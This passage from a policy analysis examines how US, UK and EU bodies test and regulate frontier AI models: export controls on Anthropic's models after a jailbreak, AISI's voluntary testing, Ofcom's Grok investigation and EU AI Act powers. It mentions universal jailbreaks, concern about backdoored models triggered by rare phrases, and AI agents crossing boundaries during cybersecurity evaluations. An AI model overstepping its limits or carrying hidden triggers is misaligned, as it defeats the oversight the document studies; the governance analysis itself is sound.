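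Moussouris had said that no meaningful fix existed, and gave this as a reason to leave the model alone. On the draft's scale it would be a reason for more concern, because the draft lists the absence of any near-term remedy as a ground for raising a jailbreak's level. The draft doesn't make clear whether an assessor can use that ground to raise the level of a finding that scored zero on capability gain.

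On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS had proposed a different set of axes: universality, depth, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and how widely people can obtain it. Depth means whether the jailbreak works on a single question, across a conversation or through a long autonomous task, so it would have captured AISI's progress directly. CNAS also proposed that CAISI and the NSA receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other developers' models and assess their severity. This arrangement is better because Anthropic ran the crucial comparison with weaker models itself, when a public body could have run it in the first days and produced a result both sides believed.

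Anthropic's scale doesn't seem to have become an agreed standard. Anthropic evidently still refers people to the draft, since the system card for a later model, Fable 5.1, links to the post that contains it. But there is little public sign that CAISI, the Commerce Department or any other government body has adopted the scale, and an official who hears of the next jailbreak may have no more of a common scale than Bessent did.

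## The place of test results in US law and policy

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited no test result in the June 12 letter that took Fable 5 offline, and the law probably didn't require one. American export rules are based on who might get a technology and what they would do with it. The June executive order on AI sets up tests but attaches no consequences to the results. Officials can therefore give a finding by CAISI or the NSA a lot of weight or none, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

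### The letter and the rules behind it

BIS normally controls a technology by publishing a rule that binds every exporter. An "is informed" letter is faster because it goes privately to one company and takes effect at once, without a draft rule or public comment. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

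Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called it unprecedented to apply export controls both to AI models and to providing access to them.

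Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations covers military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

The military-intelligence rule is an odd basis for Lutnick's ban on all foreign nationals. The rule concerns the intelligence services of a few hostile states, but the ban also cut off ordinary Fable 5 users in countries such as Norway. In the ban's defence, a narrower one might have been easy to evade, because Anthropic couldn't check nationality reliably and a Russian intelligence officer would be unlikely to identify himself when signing up. But the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence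 uses the two models made possible.

Press reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for why they were necessary, while a Reuters story published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), says he noted a risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere. He most likely named this risk but gave no evidence that these models posed it.

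### Whether using a model remotely is an export

A person who uses Fable 5 sends text to a server and gets text back. If that exchange isn't an export, the Commerce Department had no power under export law to cut off ordinary users, however serious the jailbreak was.

Rozenshtein considered what the department might be controlling. Export law applies most clearly to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people the company might need to repair its safeguards.

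The department could instead treat the model's answers as exports. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and working attack code might qualify. The safeguard tests would then matter in law as well as in policy. A ban on all foreign use is hard to justify if the filters reliably stop such answers, because there is little to control, but it looks more reasonable if anyone can strip the filters away. Rozenshtein therefore thought the department would have to defend its order by arguing that Anthropic's guardrails were inadequate, which the two sides disagreed about.

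The broadest theory is that access to the running model is itself an export. Export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend them to remote access. The bill's passage suggests that existing law doesn't cover such access. Rozenshtein still called the legal authority for the June order plausible and the facts murky.

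The Harvard essay is more sceptical. It concentrates on foreign nationals inside the United States, whom the letter also covered. Giving them controlled technology counts as a "deemed export" only if the technology or source code is "released". In 2016 BIS explained that potential access is not a release, and that seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily one either. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

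The department could reply that a foreign laboratory might ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has often complained of this. The essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations leave object code out of the definition of a deemed export. The comparison is good, though it is weaker if distilling a model is much easier than reverse-engineering a program.

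The department was probably worried about misuse of the model's answers rather than distillation. It lifted its controls after Anthropic added a filter against one way of asking for exploits. That filter would not stop a laboratory from collecting millions of harmless answers to train its own model.

According to the essay, the other legal routes are no easier. The regulations exempt software that is already widely available, which gives Anthropic a plausible defence. The Biden administration had created a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. Sanctions law can cover some cloud services, but it protects "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

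Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company and Anthropic customer, made these arguments in a lawsuit it filed against the government in Washington on June 23. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model. It claims that the order exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers law used for American sanctions. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction.

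The department withdrew the controls a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on the complaint. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that is no longer in force, unless the government seems likely to do the same thing again. It therefore remains undecided whether remote use is an export, and BIS could still send a similar letter to another developer.

### What the law required before the letter

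The deciding question under Section 744.22 is whether there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. The section does not require consulting CAISI or measuring how well the safeguards work.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress tried to find out what evidence the department had used. On June 18 they sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked for an explanation of the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order, and for the names of the agencies and outside evaluators that took part. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight models that anyone can download, had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had received the factual basis for the concern and a chance to fix it. They requested answers by June 26 and offered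 to hear them in a classified session if necessary. The department doesn't seem to have published a reply.

The members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, in their reading, the 2018 act requires before officials control an emerging technology. The answer may depend on which provision authorized the order. The military-intelligence rule allows an immediate letter but covers only certain countries. The emerging-technology provision is broader but may require the process the members asked about. By citing both, Lutnick could claim the speed of the first and the breadth of the second, but a court might well have asked whether either was enough by itself.

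A court would have had much more trouble examining the evidence. The 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which judges normally ask whether an agency had evidence and gave reasons. A challenger can still argue that the agency violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but a federal district court dismissed an earlier challenge that made both arguments against the same regulations. This helps explain why Legion's complaint focuses on the limits of the statutes.

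A judge could decide whether remote use is an export without reading Amazon's report or a CAISI evaluation, because the dispute is about the meaning of words. If the government won that argument, the judge might not need to consider the technical evidence. Anthropic also got no hearing before the letter arrived, only a phone call and, by its own account, 90 minutes.

### Kessler's testimony

At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, about the warning from Amazon's chief executive. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

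When Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the Commerce Department handled assessments, and pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter.

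If BIS leaves assessment to CAISI, a CAISI assessment should have been the technical basis for the order. Yet the only public CAISI view of Fable 5 is the one Anthropic relayed on June 30, that the old and new safeguards were both extremely strong. CAISI may have given BIS a less favorable view before June 12. BIS may instead have relied on the NSA, which had reportedly concluded that the guardrails could be removed. Or Kessler may have been describing how the department generally divides its work, without meaning that CAISI had assessed this jailbreak in the hours before the letter.

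CAISI published nothing, so nobody outside the government can tell which of these happened. This helps an enforcer, who can rely on the authority of expert testers without any risk that a reader will compare the decision with what they found. The testers are worse off because they can't correct an official who overstates their findings. Congress could still ask to see the assessment in private, and after Kessler's answer it has good reason to.

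The documents that ended the controls credit the analysis to BIS or to the Commerce Department as a whole. In the June 26 letter that let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, the department said it had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Lutnick had found the safeguards appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick's June 30 announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, credits BIS with evaluating the diversion risks "now presented" by Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

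BIS has expertise in diversion, which means a technology ending up with the wrong user. But when Fable 5 came back on July 1, it was available to the general public, including foreigners. The filters and Anthropic's promises to the government had changed, while the range of possible users was as wide as before. The judgement that diversion had become less dangerous must have depended heavily on whether the new filter worked, and CAISI had tested it. Test results probably influenced the decision to lift the controls, although nothing obliged Lutnick to consult them.

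Several lawmakers disliked how BIS had acted. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler expected more rules on the release of frontier models but told a Republican critic that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

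Ami Bera, another Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation and asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the pathway in the June executive order. That makes the pathway much less voluntary than it appears in the order. The lesson also fits the Fable 5 case oddly, because BIS used those tools on Anthropic even though the company had submitted its models for government testing. A developer could reasonably conclude that cooperation offers little protection.

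### Executive Order 14409

Kessler's pathway is section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before Lutnick's letter. The order gave the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the NSA) and the Homeland Security Secretary (acting through the director of CISA) 60 days, until August 1, to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. They must consult several officials, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

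A model that scores above a threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Read strictly, "such a determination" refers to setting the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as also including deciding whether each model is covered. That reading is sensible because section 3 gives that decision to nobody else.

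The order does not mention measuring safeguards. The June dispute was about whether Fable 5's filters worked, and a benchmark that measured only the model's capabilities would not have settled it.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will count as covered, and can help choose the trusted partners that get a covered model early. The order requires protection for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the model is released to partners. That release may come well before the public launch, while the developer is still working on the filters for the public version, so testers could use the whole period without seeing the safeguards that ordinary users will have.

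The order also doesn't specify what should happen if testers are alarmed by what they find. It sets no pass mark, and it doesn't require the NSA to share its results with BIS or require BIS to read them before acting. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance, but this limits only section 3. A later section preserves every power that agencies already hold by law, so BIS could demand an export licence ten days later without contradicting the order. Under the same section, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that hands over its model for 30 days and hears no objection gains no legal protection against BIS.

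The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says coverage could have gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. It adds that the collected details of models and cyber threats could attract attackers, and that the order relies on existing budgets.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. It suggests using federally funded centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres have the necessary security facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from AI companies. However, they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A Lincoln Laboratory team could spot a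 broken test question or a scoring mistake, but it might hesitate to tell its sponsor that the threshold itself was wrong.

There is also a case for leaving the job with the NSA. Its staff know what foreign hackers can already do, and a useful threshold depends on that. Each extra assessor would also be another group with access to secret tests. The Federation's other suggestion, that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, is easier to accept. The order has no such criteria, although the choice determines which companies get the strongest models early.

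### The August framework and the halt to public reports

The White House says it finished the voluntary framework on August 1, the day it was due, but it has described the contents only in general terms. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for the nonprofit group Protect Democracy, reports that neither the participating companies nor the legal basis is public. The group filed a freedom of information request in August and sued four government offices on September 1 to enforce it. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but around the end of October the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* in The Information.

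Allen argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. That claim goes further than the executive order, which gives nobody a veto over releases. Kessler's remark about the tools available to BIS makes the claim more plausible, though, and the administration could easily answer it by publishing the framework.

On June 10, two days before Lutnick's letter, Hsiao wrote about the reported halt to CAISI's public reports. Congress began asking in August why the reports had ended, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The story compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI never had a comparable duty. The Congressional Research Service noted that the centre's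 earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. The centre therefore had few grounds to object when someone told it to stop.

The Associated Press also reported in November that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to an office of the White House. It cited two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. The informality is itself a problem. If Congress or the president transferred the centre openly, someone would have to write down who supervises its work and who may change its findings. Under an informal arrangement, a scientist who softens a conclusion after a call from the White House might leave no record of the reason. That matters to BIS as much as to the public, because an enforcer that relies on CAISI for assessments needs to know whether they reflect the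 testers' view or the president's.

The administration has said little in public about why it wants secrecy, but the order suggests some of the reasons, since it makes the benchmark classified and protects developers' confidential information. Parts of the case for secrecy are strong. Once a test set is public, developers can train their models on it and attackers can study it. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability would also help a foreign intelligence service decide which model's weights to steal.

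These are good reasons to hide test questions, working exploits and perhaps detailed scores, but not the rules of a voluntary programme or the names of the companies in it. A testing body can publish a conclusion and withhold the dangerous details. AISI did this when it told the public that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly defended networks but didn't explain how.

### The supply-chain designation

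In an earlier dispute with Anthropic, the government acted under rules that specified who had to assess the risk. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and he made the formal determination on March 3.

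Two statutes allow the government to designate a company a supply chain risk. Section 3252 of title 10 covers Defense Department contracts, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 could exclude a company from all federal contracts, as Lawfare explained. The department used both, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The secretary must consult the relevant officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered. The department's regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

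In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California compared these requirements with what the department had done. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating the disputed contract with Anthropic at the time. Michael said his office had taken over risk assessments for AI after a reorganisation, but he did not say that the department had changed its regulation. Nothing in the record discussed a less intrusive measure.

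Michael warned that Claude might contain backdoors or hidden biases, that it might drift as Anthropic added new data, and that Anthropic might disable it during a military operation. The department could already check for some of these faults, because it and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before operational use, without Anthropic's supervision. Once a model is installed, Anthropic can't change it or shut it down. The record contains no explanation of why testing would miss drift or bias.

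The rest of the government didn't act as though Claude were dangerous either. In 2025 the department granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. By April, according to news reports cited in the order, the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos.

Testing would not have resolved every concern, because a model trained to misbehave only when a rare phrase appears in its input could pass thousands of ordinary tests. The judges in the second case questioned lawyers closely about the "black box" nature of the technology, Notice & Comment reported. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model, which left distrust of the company as the only ground specific to Anthropic. In June, officials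 again complained about the company's attitude as well as its technology.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process, violated section 3252 and acted arbitrarily. She rejected the government's argument that its procedural errors were harmless, because the missing steps were central to the designation and Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information.

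The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the 2018 act. It refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld the exclusion on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude presented a national-security risk covered by the statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The court considered it the secretary's responsibility to weigh the risks of a new technology, according to the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

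MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government had told the appeals court the two designations were distinct actions under different statutes. The rulings therefore don't strictly contradict each other, but they show how much depends on the judge. Lin read the record closely, asked who had written the assessment and noticed that it ignored the department's own testing. The majority in Washington gave the secretary much more room to judge the risk. A legal duty to assess a risk doesn't constrain an enforcer much if courts accept almost any assessment.

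On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's own words pointed to different threats (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse expected it to take this one too (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). By November 20, the court had not decided whether to do so.

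## The United Kingdom, where the testing body has no powers

In June 2026 an American enforcer acted quickly, perhaps without a test that justified it. The British testing body, AISI, can study a model for weeks, but nobody in Britain has a general power to act on what it finds. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, that "AISI is not a regulator". The country has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

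AISI grew out of a taskforce that began work in April 2023, and it was the first government-backed AI safety body, according to the OECD. It is a research organisation inside a government department, so it answers to ministers. It can't block a release, fine a developer or recall a model, and it gets access to models by agreement with developers. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called this work "voluntary collaboration" in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer to Parliament.

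The developer's consent matters most before release. Once a model is on sale, AISI's staff can use it as customers, and they can download an open-weight model without anyone's permission. But only the developer can supply an unreleased model or a version with the safeguards removed. AISI's findings on an open-weight model may come too late to matter, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

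### Where an adverse finding can go

AISI can take a finding to the developer first, as it did with its unfinished jailbreak of Fable 5. It probably has its greatest effect this way, since engineers can start work on a jailbreak the day they see it. The developer still decides whether to fix the flaw, delay the release or release the model anyway, and outsiders often never learn that there was a decision to make.

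AISI can also publish warnings. In July 2026 it said that cheap tests may understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). As with jailbreaks, a short test can miss something rare. If a model breaks into a test network in 1 of every 100 attempts, a team that can afford only 10 attempts will see no break-in about 90% of the time. The warning applies to the tests developers run on their own models, but AISI can't order a developer to spend more on them.

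AISI can advise ministers. On 29 November its directors wrote to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and published it that afternoon. But he had no power over a model to use in response, and he called for an international deal at the G20 in 2027.

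It is less clear how a finding would reach a regulator. AISI has a joint team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry, which ministers announced in a statement to Parliament. A referral to a regulator would help only if the finding concerned something that regulator may police. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 against websites and apps. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, and the Competition and Markets Authority deals with competition and consumer protection. If a jailbreak gets a chatbot to write attack code in a private conversation, that probably falls outside the remit of all three.

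### A universal jailbreak in six hours

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on the market after AISI found a six-hour universal jailbreak for it in April. If AISI had thought OpenAI's response inadequate, it could have complained to OpenAI, published its view or written to a minister, who could have telephoned the company. Neither AISI nor the minister could have required a better filter, a delay or a withdrawal from British users. The MPs on the committee listed the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model among ten gaps in British law. They also warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when a company and a public body disagree about a model's safety.

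Leaving GPT-5.5 on sale may well have been right, given that AISI has broken every model's safeguards. The decision required weighing the jailbreak against what the model could do and what its users would lose. In Britain that decision was up to OpenAI, which also had the most to lose from a withdrawal.

The stakes were higher with Mythos 5 because it had done so well against AISI's simulated company network. Only the US government cut off British users' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it did so for its own reasons.

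### Ofcom's investigation of Grok

Ofcom has the kind of power AISI lacks, but over online services rather than models. In early January 2026, people were using the Grok chatbot's account on the social network X to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later, according to its *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026).

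Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

Ofcom mentions no AISI test in that statement or on its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It collected its own evidence by sending X legally binding requests for information, and in February it announced an audit in which its researchers would study X and Grok using accounts and devices under Ofcom's control, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*.

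An AISI test wouldn't have settled the case, because Ofcom has to judge how X runs its service. It must decide whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal images, took proportionate steps to prevent them and removed them quickly. AISI could have shown that Grok would make such images on request, but that was already widely known by January.

The Online Safety Act also left Ofcom unable to investigate much of what Grok did. The Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. When a chatbot makes an image in a private conversation without searching the internet, the image generally falls outside the Act unless it is pornographic or other users can see it. Ofcom could therefore investigate X for spreading the images, but it could not investigate xAI, Grok's developer, for illegal images that the standalone Grok service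 created. Ofcom was still considering a narrower case against xAI over age checks for pornography.

The ICO could examine how Grok was developed as well as how it was deployed, and on 3 February it opened its own investigation into X and xAI covering both. The investigation will consider, among other things, whether the companies had appropriate safeguards against using personal data to make harmful images. That is much closer to what AISI measures, and a safeguard test could be useful evidence. The ICO has had some success with AI developers more generally. In October it announced that ten of them had changed their data practices (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

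Ofcom's case has moved slowly. X said within weeks that it had taken measures against the images, but in June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such material was still there. Ofcom also found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them, a flaw that had little to do with the reports about Grok that started the investigation. X fixed it at once, and on 14 October Ofcom dropped the child-protection part of the case without making a finding, narrowing the investigation to X's duties on illegal content.

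Nine months in, Ofcom hadn't reached even a provisional decision on the illegal images. It promised another update before the end of the year, and the case remains open. Some of the delay is due to fairness, because X has a right to see the provisional findings and answer them in full. Anthropic, which says it got 90 minutes in June, would probably have preferred Ofcom's procedure. But nine months would be far too long if a model could help somebody attack a hospital.

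### The American request to see models first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request showed how easily AISI could lose its access. Politico first reported the request on 24 September and traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day.

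A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners. The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy didn't stop AISI from testing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June.

Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations, and AISI's director acknowledged that his staff had no access to it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September, but neither company confirmed that it had kept these models from AISI.

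The American reasoning makes some sense. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws, a government will want to patch its own computers before more people can use the model. But AISI is a small group of an ally's officials, and shutting it out also hurts Americans, because AISI is very good at finding jailbreaks. If it finds one before release, the developer can fix it before criminals look for it.

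On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had commented by then. Britain had no legal means of getting the models while the request stood, and it would have none if the administration changed its mind again.

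According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, MPs reported in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite the agreement at the 2023 summit. They asked the next government to name the companies that had refused access.

### What a tester might leave unsaid

AISI needs access to each developer's next model, and the developer knows it, so AISI has reasons to give the developer plenty of time before publishing, to use mild language, and to describe industry trends when its evidence is about one firm. Its staff could do all this without being dishonest, since a careful scientist can nearly always find a defensible reason to wait for one more experiment.

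There is little direct evidence that AISI has held back. Its staff announced their progress against Fable 5 on the day the model was released, which was presumably unwelcome to Anthropic, and its letter to Burnham was blunt. The passage on AI building AI that Burnham read to MPs refers to "AI companies" without naming one, but that may be tact, or the point may apply to several of them. Outsiders can't tell from published reports alone whether AISI softened a finding or the finding was mild to begin with.

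AISI also has some leverage over developers. A company that shut it out after a critical report would look as though it had something to hide, and would lose free testing by very capable people. AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1 because of an American policy, which it could not have avoided by staying on good terms with Anthropic. It may therefore have to worry about offending the US government as well as the companies. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

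### Whether the tester should also have powers

Much of the case for keeping AISI out of enforcement is that developers will more readily hand over an unreleased model, explain how its filters work and admit their worries to testers who can't fine them. This matters more in Britain than in the United States, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and the British government has little power over them. Enforcement work could also make recruitment harder. AISI competes with the developers for people who can break a frontier model's safeguards, and those people may not want to spend their days preparing evidence for an appeal. The committee attributes AISI's success so far to voluntary cooperation and its access to talent, and wants to protect both.

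The argument against this arrangement is that a finding may have no effect. If AISI reports that a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer decides what to do. That is tolerable while developers cooperate and models can do only limited harm, but the safeguard is weakest against a reckless developer, who is most likely to ignore a warning or refuse the test.

Both arguments can be partly right, because another body could hold the power and make decisions using evidence from AISI. Developers would then be somewhat more guarded with AISI, since anything they told it might reach an enforcer. But the engineers who test models wouldn't have to run prosecutions, and AISI could take its warnings to a body able to act on them. Ofcom's experience suggests that this body would also need the power to take temporary action while it investigates, with a quick right of appeal.

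The government has been promising an AI law for some time. In July 2025 a minister, Feryal Clark, told Parliament that it would bring forward legislation (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In August the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, responded that any bill should settle several questions, including who decides what "safe AI" means and what powers regulators would have to intervene (MLex, *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says*, 2025).

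Ministers have since moved faster on chatbots than on frontier models. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told MPs in May 2026 that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. This could close the gap Ofcom encountered with the standalone Grok service, but it would do little about a model that writes attack code at a user's request.

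Ministers have been more hesitant about testing itself. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that, after AI agents crossed boundaries during cybersecurity evaluations, the government left open the possibility of a legal basis for tests before release. Narayan would consider compulsory testing if the existing mechanisms failed, according to UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

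That month it proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such a power could end AISI's dependence on consent, if ministers gave AISI the job and an American company obeyed. It is doubtful that the company would obey if Washington had asked it to do the opposite. A power to test also wouldn't include a power to stop a release, and the committee, reporting a month later, still listed the lack of a testing power and the lack of a power to stop releases as separate gaps.

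## The European Union, where one office tests and enforces

The European Union already has the powers that British ministers are still discussing. Under its 2024 AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand access to a general-purpose model, test it and require its developer to withdraw it. The Commission's AI Office does this work. Earlier in 2026 the office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

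Developers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could begin enforcing them only on 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission, and must assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the dangers that come with very capable models and could affect the whole EU. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reported that most leading Western developers, though not Meta, have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. The Commission says the AI Office will still begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", and may use its powers where those fall short.

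The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The changes postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They seem to have left the Commission's main powers over general-purpose models unchanged, since the consolidated text shows no amendments to Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101.

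### What the Commission must show

The table gives the threshold for each step, taken from the European Commission's *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*. The Commission can start without an alert and can skip steps.

| Step | Article | What the panel or the Commission must show |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel | 90 | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class |
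| Request for information | 91 | The information is necessary to assess the developer's compliance |
| Evaluation of the model | 92 | Earlier information was insufficient, or the aim is to investigate a systemic risk |
| Order to reduce a risk | 93 | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
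| Fine | 101 | The developer intentionally or negligently broke the rules, or failed to comply with a request |

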